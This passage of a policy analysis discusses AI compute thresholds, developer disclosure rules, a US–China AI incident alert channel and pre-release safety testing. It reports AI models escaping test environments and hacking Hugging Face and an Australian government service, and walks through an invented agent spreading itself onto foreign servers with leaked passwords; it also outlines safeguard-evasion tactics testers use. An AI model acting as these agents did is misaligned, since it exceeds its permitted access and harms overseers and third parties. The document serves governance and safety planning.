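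How much the errors matter depends on what the rule requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers who cross a threshold only have to register, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. Restricting how developers can release a model requires carefully weighing the benefits and drawbacks. Hooker would answer that even paperwork takes up the time of scarce government experts, who could be examining models already in use. That is a fair concern for a small agency, but registration takes little work, and without it the agency would not know which models to examine. The argument for using a compute threshold is much weaker when models that cross it are banned.

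### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 20 months. When they wrote in July 2024, developers or outside analysts had placed only a handful of models above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 such models by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

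Meanwhile, models below the threshold become more capable. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only 10^24 a little over two years later. A threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some that are as capable as those it first covered.

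Distillation can shorten that wait. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student model that learns from a stronger teacher and becomes nearly as capable, but needs less than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to produce synthetic training data, though this is usually far less than the compute used to train the teacher. A company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

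Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, also falls below the compute threshold. EU guidelines generally presume that a modified model is a new one if modifying it takes more than a third of the original compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For the 70-billion-parameter example, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of pre-training compute, which here is less than about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

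Reinforcement learning can now add far more computation to training than it did in 2024. In this method, the model attempts many problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good results. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later stages added so little at the time. But in July 2025 the developer xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model on the scale of pre-training. If the developer in the example did the same, the total would double to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The model would then cross the EU threshold under the AI Act's cumulative count, but not under Heim and Koessler's. Their advice now looks out of date on this point, and a protocol should count all the stages.

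The training total excludes compute spent when a model runs, known as inference compute. A user can have the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites research that found improvements made after training raised performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. With such gains, the model in the example would perform like a typical model trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Hooker takes this as a reason to distrust thresholds, while Heim and Koessler suggest setting them about ten times lower as a margin of safety.

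*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that adding inference compute to the count would probably not solve the problem, because the result would depend on how each customer uses the model. It suggests, as one possibility, keeping the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one for some other systems. The benefits of extra inference are also limited. A model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, might make little use of 100,000 times more inference compute.

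### Revising the number, and testing what it finds

The main proposals provide for revising their thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year, and would later let an international agency adjust the threshold. Heim and Koessler want a review at least every couple of months. The AI Act instructs the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when technological change requires it, without a vote on a new law.

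The European Commission has clear legal authority to revise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models, but it has been slow to act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would soon brief governments on its plans. By April 2026, it had still not committed to a change. Rival governments that must all consent to a revision will probably take longer.

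Governments may not even agree on whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Miotti and Wasil expect the threshold they propose to fall, because dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold either way. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which supports lowering it. But they also bring more small developers under the rules, and society may learn to cope with models that once seemed risky, which both support raising it.

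An automatic formula would avoid some of these arguments. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Hooker would examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Hooker's approach would keep the workload predictable, but ranking the models requires data on all of them. It would also select the same share of models each year, regardless of how many were dangerous.

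The other reply to Hooker is to use compute only as a first filter. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a model that crosses the threshold is reported and studied more closely, and capability evaluations then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The AI Act comes close to this. A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

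That second power is the main protection against small but capable models, but it works only if someone notices them. A protocol could let each AI safety institute nominate a model for testing based on its public scores, whatever its compute. This would not help with models that a company keeps to itself. Rules that apply before training begins would have to rely on planned compute, despite its faults, because there would be no model to test yet.

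## What would developers and states have to disclose?

The lightest duty a protocol can impose is to report something about the models it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, explains why lawmakers might start with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Disclosure gives governments evidence for later rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure because, unlike a requirement to get approval before release, it leaves developers room to experiment.

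### Who receives the information

If testers find a phrase that makes a model ignore its safety training, the developer's home regulator needs the exact phrase to judge whether a repair works. A partner government whose hospitals use the model needs to know that a flaw exists and when the developer will fix it. An international body could work with only a count of such flaws across all developers. Publishing the phrase would let anyone use it.

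Each possible audience for disclosures has a drawback. A home regulator can demand documents and keep them secret under its own law, but it may want to protect a national champion. A partner government has good reason to read declarations sceptically, but in an agreement between the United States and China it is also the developer's main foreign competitor. An international body would employ people from many states, any of whom might pass secrets to their own governments. Publication carries the highest risk of misuse, although outside researchers and customers may notice false claims that a small agency would miss.

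Arms control treaties have dealt with this by giving treaty partners more detail than the public. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bombers twice a year and released mainly totals to the public. The exchanges stopped after Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### What they could disclose

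Notice of a planned training run gives governments time to prepare tests before the model exists. It also reduces the chance that one state will discover another's largest project through spies and assume the worst. But it reveals how much computing capacity a developer can spare, and roughly when its next product will appear. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. Scholefield and colleagues note that the revoked US executive order also imposed reporting duties above its threshold. Those duties covered planned runs as well as current ones.

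Outsiders would learn most from a declaration of finished models about those that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, as no disclosure rule applied. OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. If a company declared an internal model publicly, rivals would learn that a stronger system exists and perhaps what it is for. Keeping the declaration confidential would be a better response to this problem than not requiring one.

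Governments can use test results to prepare, for example by repairing public software before a model that is good at hacking becomes widely available. But attackers can also learn from detailed results, and a rival's armed forces can use them to see what is now possible. Scores are also easy to misread. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's point that a model without a tested ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model with the ability is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A useful declaration would therefore include each test's score and explain how the developer ran the test.

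A description of safeguards helps a government judge whether users can reach a dangerous ability, but the more precisely it describes a filter, the more it helps someone trying to get around it. Disclosing security measures raises a similar problem. Other states have an interest in knowing that the weights are hard to steal, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards, but a full account would show which attackers the developer cannot stop.

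Disclosing government and military use of AI could make each side less likely to overestimate how far the other has automated its forces, but it could also expose operations and targets. Existing rules mostly do not cover this use. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. States could start by disclosing aggregate figures, such as the total H100-equivalents their armed forces use for AI. They could also confirm in writing that a person approves major military operations, as Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen.

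### Four existing sets of reporting rules

Negotiators could build on the four regimes in the table, which already collect information from developers. The discussion of alerts covers incident reports, which have their own deadlines.

| Regime | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign and have models with "systemic risk" | A safety framework and a Model Report | The European AI Office | Framework at least two weeks before release; Model Report by release |
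| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework, a transparency report, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public for the first two; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the summaries | Transparency report by release; summaries normally every three months |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | Answers to a common questionnaire on risk, security and governance | The public | Not tied to a model's release |
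| China's filing rules | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Details of the algorithm and a safety self-assessment | The Cyberspace Administration of China | In practice, before launch |

The EU code is the most detailed. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a Model Report to describe the model's design, training and uses, including any use in developing other models. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must explain how it was scored and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself.

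For its most capable models, a developer must normally update the report every six months and send the AI Office any update within five business days after the update is confirmed. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies the main justification immediately. Developers may redact only what national security law requires them to withhold.

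California allows much more redaction. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The difference makes sense because California's transparency reports go to the public, while the EU's Model Reports go to a regulator. California also has developers submit summaries of risks from internal use confidentially. The Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law and told the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

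The Hiroshima framework comes from the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run it since February 2025. Companies all answer the same questionnaire, which makes them easier to compare, but most answers describe an organisation's general practices, so they may reveal little about a particular new model.

China's rules, which date from 2022 and 2023, give its government experience of collecting safety assessments from developers, which would help if China had to gather declarations for a protocol. However, the assessments deal mostly with the content a service might show users, including political content that the state forbids. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China.

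### How well has reporting worked?

It is too early to judge the EU code by its results. The duties behind it took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. Full Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

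Even so, the chapter is a likely model for drafters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it may shape what governments elsewhere expect of developers. The European think tank interface (2025) described the duties behind the chapter as the world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments, although China already required safety assessments that address different risks.

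SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the July hack exposed a gap in it. The state found that the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI, and according to Constantin, none of them triggered the law. All three companies therefore chose to tell the public about serious failures. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. New York and Illinois have nevertheless followed California's approach, enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

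About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the Hiroshima framework's first round in 2025. That is a fair start for a voluntary scheme, but a company with something to hide can stay out. China's system, by contrast, is legally binding and has high participation. The government had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The public register lists the services and their providers but not the assessments, so other governments learn little about safety from it.

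### A specimen declaration

The declaration below borrows from the EU's Model Report and California's summaries of internal use. The developer, Northlake AI, and its model, Heron-3, are fictional. The risk levels use a scale from 0 to 4 that the parties are assumed to have agreed on.

| Field | Home regulator | Partner governments and international body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Northlake AI, State A; Heron-3 | Same | Same, from release |
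| Status on 3 May 2027 | In use by staff since 3 March; release planned for 14 June | Same | Release date, once announced |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training; 1.2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Above the reporting threshold |
| Size and data | 200 billion parameters; 40 trillion tokens; list of data sources | Withheld | General types of data |
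| Hardware | 20,000 H100-equivalents for 87 days at 40% of full speed; address of site | Country of site | Withheld |
| Internal use | 900 staff; writes about half the code for the next model | Helps develop the next model | Same, from release |
| Biology tests | Level 2; scores, methods and sample answers | Level 2 | Level 2, from release |
| Cyberattack tests | Level 1; scores, methods and sample answers | Level 1 | Level 1, from release |
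| Safeguards | Filter on biology requests; identity checks; one known way round the filter, with repair due on 20 May | Filter and identity checks; one flaw under repair | Filter and identity checks |
| Security of weights | Should stop criminal groups but perhaps not a foreign state; full list of measures | Meets the agreed minimum | Outside review completed in April |
| Government use | One contract with the health ministry; no known military use | Civilian use only | Same, from release |
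| Next change | Further training in August, up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP | New declaration due before August | Withheld |
| Signed | Chief risk officer, 3 May 2027 | Same | Same, from release |

The regulator can check these figures against each other. The 6ND formula gives 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so 20,000 of them running at 40% for 87 days perform about 6 × 10^25, which matches the declared total. Northlake could still have invented consistent numbers, and detecting that would take inspections or other verification.

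The entry on security shows why a partner government may need less detail than a regulator. If State A's partner is a rival with a capable intelligence service, telling it that Northlake could not keep out a foreign state would encourage it to break in.

Heron-3's total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would put it above the EU's threshold but below California's, so Northlake would not have to publish a transparency report for it under SB 53.

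### Copying, attacks and paperwork

Developers worry that disclosure will help rivals copy their work. Baker and colleagues regard models, data and code as the information that most needs protection from theft, and a declaration like Northlake's contains none of these. But the EU code requires more than that declaration includes, such as an outline of the techniques developers intend to use over the next six months and information about new designs that make training much more efficient. Even a short description of a method that works could save a competitor months of failed experiments. Those details should stay with the home regulator, at least in an agreement between rivals.

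Ranges and totals protect secrets but are less useful than exact figures. Northlake's next model could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% more than Heron-3, and partner governments would still see the same range. A national total hides each company's share only if the country has several large developers. If there are two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

A declaration could also show attackers where a model or data centre is weak. Developers can delay publication until they have repaired a flaw, and can tell the public which standard they meet without describing the equipment. A regulator's files are a harder problem, because they would detail the weaknesses of every developer it supervises and so be worth stealing. Officials could instead read the most sensitive documents at the company, but the regulator would then depend more on what the company chose to show.

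The most serious of the three objections is that disclosure produces paperwork that nobody checks. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, yet wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. A large developer might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to reveal something embarrassing.

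Written declarations have some force even before anyone inspects them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. These employees can compare the company's declaration with what they have seen at work. California is also preparing to add outside checks. In November 2026 the state released recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for transparency about AI that automates AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Two recently signed laws set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

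These protections are weaker between states. No foreign prosecutor could fine a government for a false declaration, and an employee who exposed a secret military project might face prison. A protocol could call on developers to prove particular facts using technical methods that don't reveal the underlying data. Baker and colleagues prefer this to ordinary self-reporting, but much of the technology still needs development.

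Developers also complain that fixed reporting dates take safety engineers away from safety work. The EU code partly addresses this complaint by waiving the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will be released in less than a month. An international declaration could include the same exceptions.

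## When would one country have to warn another about an AI incident?

If an AI agent breaks into a foreign power company, the warning has to go out the same day, not on a schedule like Northlake's declaration, and the sender will not yet know much. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings but have not published rules for using it.

### The US–China channel

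Cyberattacks by AI systems prompted discussion of such warnings. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, attribute the July attack on Hugging Face to a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. In early September an anonymous source said the US government wanted to work with China to monitor such attacks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), one American idea was to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

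On 20 September Bessent met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls were not part of the talks. China did not respond immediately, but at the Washington summit later that week Xi accepted a channel for AI incidents.

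On 10 November, Bessent again described the channel, saying either country could use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This threshold differs from the one he proposed in September. An accident that damaged only an American laboratory's computers might be a "serious incident" involving an American model without threatening anyone's national security. Conversely, a criminal gang could threaten national security with a downloaded Chinese model, and the Chinese government might know less about the incident than the victims.

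A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They do not appear to have answered these questions at Shenzhen or since.

The choice of staff matters because Bessent and He are economic officials, while the most dangerous incidents might involve military networks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* gives Jiang's reasoning that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack.

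### What three nuclear agreements require

Governments have written rules for urgent warnings before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents that might start a war, and in 1988 to announce missile launches in advance. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, about which the Soviet government said nothing publicly for nearly three days. By then, a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

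| Choice | Accident measures agreement, 1971 | Early notification convention, 1986 | Missile launch agreement, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Soviet Union | Open to all states; the United States and China belong | United States and Soviet Union |
| Which events | Unexplained or unauthorised incidents with a possible nuclear detonation, and unidentified objects on warning systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war; some planned launches | Accidents that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile |
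| How soon | Immediately; planned launches in advance | "Forthwith" | At least 24 hours before launch |
| What to say | Not specified | Time, place, likely cause, details of the release, weather, measurements and protective steps | Planned date, launch area and impact area |
| Duties after the message | Owner of the weapon tries to make it harmless; either side may ask for information | Sender answers questions where practicable; a companion convention covers help | None |
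| Secrecy | No specific rule | Sender may give information in confidence; reports on weapons accidents are optional | For a submarine, only the general area of ocean |

The 1988 agreement has the simplest trigger because a missile launch is easy to identify. Under the 1971 agreement, officials must judge whether an accident could lead to war, and they may be slow to conclude this about their own side's accidents. An AI protocol could follow the 1988 example by requiring an alert whenever an AI agent operates without permission on computers in another country.

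In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A protocol that required countries to alert each other about unauthorised entry would cover this incident, but one that required alerts only for serious harm probably would not, although the Australian government would surely want to know.

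Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that deadlines are harder to set for AI than for nuclear accidents because governments depend on companies to report what has happened. A government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, so companies need a shorter deadline than states.

Current domestic reporting deadlines are too long for warning another country. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

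The 1986 convention calls for extensive technical detail but lets states send it as they learn it. A first warning about an AI incident could be very short. In Jiang's proposal, a government would say whether an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It would also help to include the addresses of the affected servers and whether the developer can shut the system down, the nearest equivalents to the convention's data on wind and radiation.

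A country that receives a warning should at least have to acknowledge it and pass it to the people on duty. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. An AI protocol may also need to require the receiver to help, which the 1971 and 1988 agreements do not. If an agent is running on servers in the receiving country, that country's authorities may be the only ones with the legal power to disconnect them.

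### An escaped agent, hour by hour

In this invented case, Northlake AI, a developer in State A, is testing an agent based on its Heron-3 model. The agent, whose task is to find spare computing capacity, starts using leaked passwords to install copies of its control program on servers in State B, State A's rival.

Under the strict rule, Northlake must tell State A within one hour of suspecting that an agent is acting without permission abroad. State A then has two hours to warn State B, which must acknowledge the message within an hour. Under the loose rule, Northlake has 15 days to report to State A, which must warn State B "promptly" after confirming serious harm to State B's national security.

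| Hour | Events | Under the strict rule | Under the loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reaches 40 servers in State B | Nobody knows yet | Nobody knows yet |
| 3 | It is on 300 servers, one of them at an electricity company; Northlake notices odd traffic | Northlake's one-hour deadline starts | Northlake investigates privately |
| 4 | Northlake does not yet know the cause | Northlake tells State A | State A knows nothing |
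| 5 | The electricity company finds the intruder and traces it to State A | State B has no explanation yet | State B has no explanation |
| 6 | State B's ministers meet | State A says that a company's agent has escaped and sends the server addresses | State B calls State A, whose duty officer has heard nothing |
| 7 | The agent is still spreading | State B acknowledges the alert and disconnects servers | State B puts its cyber forces on alert |
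| 9 | Northlake cuts off the copies, and they stop | State A has told State B to expect this | State B suspects that an attacker is hiding |
| 12 | Northlake finds no sign that the weights left its network | State A passes this on | Northlake's lawyers advise that it can report later |
| 30 | Engineers in State B finish checking the power grid | State A answers their remaining questions | State B publicly accuses State A of an attack, and State A starts asking its companies |

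Northlake can stop the copies because each one sends its requests to Heron-3 on Northlake's own computers. If the agent had taken the model's weights, cutting off that access would not work. Heron-3's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost an hour, so Northlake can look for a transfer of that size in its traffic records.

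At hour 30, State A has not broken the loose rule, because it never confirmed any serious harm. Any explanation it gives now will look like an excuse, since it comes after the accusation.

The strict rule works much better here, but State B still spends an hour with an unexplained intruder in its power company, which could be too long. The American and Chinese experts cited by The Jerusalem Post warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A rule that applies only after a company notices a problem can't be relied on to work that fast. Governments could at least give notice of planned tests that might reach foreign networks, as they do for missile launches.

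The strict rule would also produce false alarms. If ten developers each reported one harmless oddity a month, State B would receive 120 alerts a year, and its officials might stop reading them carefully. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, recommends agreeing on classes of incident as well as contact points and emergency procedures. Countries could then send an immediate alert about an agent that is still active abroad, and use a weekly summary to report one that its developer has already contained.

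### Would governments use the channel, and believe it?

Earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that an AI notification system is easily achievable, but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively.

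The United States and Russia have done better with routine messages. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 agreement, are staffed around the clock. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, and when Russia suspended its participation, it said it would keep announcing missile launches under their 1988 agreement. A duty officer can send a standard form without making a political decision, whereas a leader who takes a call in a crisis may worry about looking weak. This suggests using the AI channel for regular, minor messages. The comparison is imperfect because satellites can detect a missile launch anyway, while a government has a better chance of hiding an AI accident.

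A country might not believe even a prompt alert. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. The United States and China already distrust each other's accounts of their AI companies. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. If an AI agent from one of those firms escaped, American officials would be slow to accept that nobody had ordered it.

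Technical details can help even then. In the invented case, State B can disconnect the listed servers whether or not it believes State A. If the copies stopped at the predicted time, that would not prove State A's account, since it would show only that someone in State A controls them. But an attacker has little reason to hand over a full list of its targets during the attack. Sun similarly thinks the channel as a whole requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

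Governments may also hold back because an alert reveals to a rival that a leading laboratory has lost control of a model. The reply may in turn reveal how well the receiver can monitor its own networks. But much of the technical detail can stay secret. State A does not have to explain how Heron-3 works or how the agent got past Northlake's controls, just as the 1988 agreement does not require a country to disclose a submarine's exact position.

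The decision is harder if the agent exploited an unknown flaw in widely used software. State B would need the details to protect itself, but could also use them to attack State A. State A could send the server addresses at once and withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker has a fix ready. That would leave State B exposed for longer, so a protocol should set a limit on the delay.

Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of lawsuits and lost customers. A protocol could state that an alert is not an admission of legal fault. Al-Sayed, however, worries that a channel between governments would hide failures that developers should answer for. Publishing a report once the danger has passed would partly address that concern.

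Some warnings could go directly between companies. Shortly before the Washington summit, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). With such a channel, Northlake might have warned the electricity company at hour 4, before either government was ready to act. But Northlake could not have told State B's ministers whether State A's armed forces were involved, so the governments would still need their own channel.

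## How would AI models be tested before release?

Testing before release gives governments a chance to find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard while the developer can still hold the model back, whereas an alert channel helps only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But a developer can leave a voluntary agreement. A protocol could make testing mandatory, and would then have to spell out each step.

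### The steps of a testing duty

Testers need notice, because preparing good tests takes time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said it had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. In the invented case of Northlake AI, staff start using Heron-3 on 3 March, the company declares it on 3 May, and release is due on 14 June. Testers would have almost fifteen weeks if they got the model when staff did, but six if they got it after the declaration. A protocol could set a minimum testing period that starts when testers have working access, so that a developer can't shorten it by delaying access.

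The protocol must then say how much of the model the testers can see.

| Level of access | What testers can do | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black box") | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer would | Standard question sets; attempts to get round safeguards | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Partial ("grey box") | Also see some inner workings, such as the model's written reasoning | Finding out why a model gave an answer | Reveals some trade secrets |
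| Full ("white box") | Examine the weights and the activity inside the model, and train it further | Finding out what a thief could make the model do | Testers could leak or steal the weights |

Capability tests come next, ranging from written questions to long tasks in which the model works as an agent with software tools. OpenAI explains that an agent's results depend on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. A model that fails with a poor harness may succeed with a better one, so testers should report what claim their setup could support. They also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

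Safeguard tests use the version of the model that customers will get. Testers try to make it help with something dangerous by rewording requests, splitting them into harmless-looking parts or using known tricks. These tests matter most for a model that has already shown a dangerous ability.

The developer then combines the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks stay below an agreed limit. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a safety case today might rest on tests showing that a model lacks some ability, while later ones might use mathematical proofs. Miotti and Wasil want developers to carry the burden of proof, as they do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet.

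An outside reader can find weak points in such an argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to know both, since the second affects how closely it should watch the next model.

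After testing, somebody must decide whether the developer may release the model, perhaps only to restricted groups of users. The UK AISI has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so the decision also depends on how much remaining doubt governments will accept. The protocol also has to specify what happens if the testers run out of time. If the developer may release the model anyway, an understaffed institute will let models through before it has finished testing them. But if the developer must wait, an institute can block a foreign product by working slowly.

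Finally, developers keep changing their models. Northlake plans further training for Heron-3 in August, using up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 8% of the original total. EU guidelines presume that further training creates a new model only when it reaches one-third of the original total, but a small amount of training can remove safeguards or add skills. A better rule would require a short set of tests after any further training, and the full set if the scores changed. Giving a model new tools should also count as a change, because one that can now run code or operate laboratory equipment may be dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

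### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get help with a biological weapon from Heron-3, and its safeguards block all of them. If the safeguards really failed once in every 100 attempts, the chance of 300 clean results would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If a model's safeguards failed in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts would be just under 5%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. After 300 attempts without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, though it could be very close to 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a clean run is 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing that safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

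If the filter fails on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Northlake could reduce that chance by closing accounts after a few blocked requests, so testers should examine the account controls along with the filter.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers would do. If the testers used only 10 different tricks and reworded each one 30 times, the 300 attempts might provide little more evidence than 10. Ten attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even a very large number of attempts would miss a trick that none of the testers thought of, which an attacker could find and share.

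### Does passing a dangerous-capability test mean danger?

Righetti argues that a model can pass a capability test for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. He suggests that testers start with the evidence that would convince a sceptical government and work backwards to a practical test. One of his examples is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

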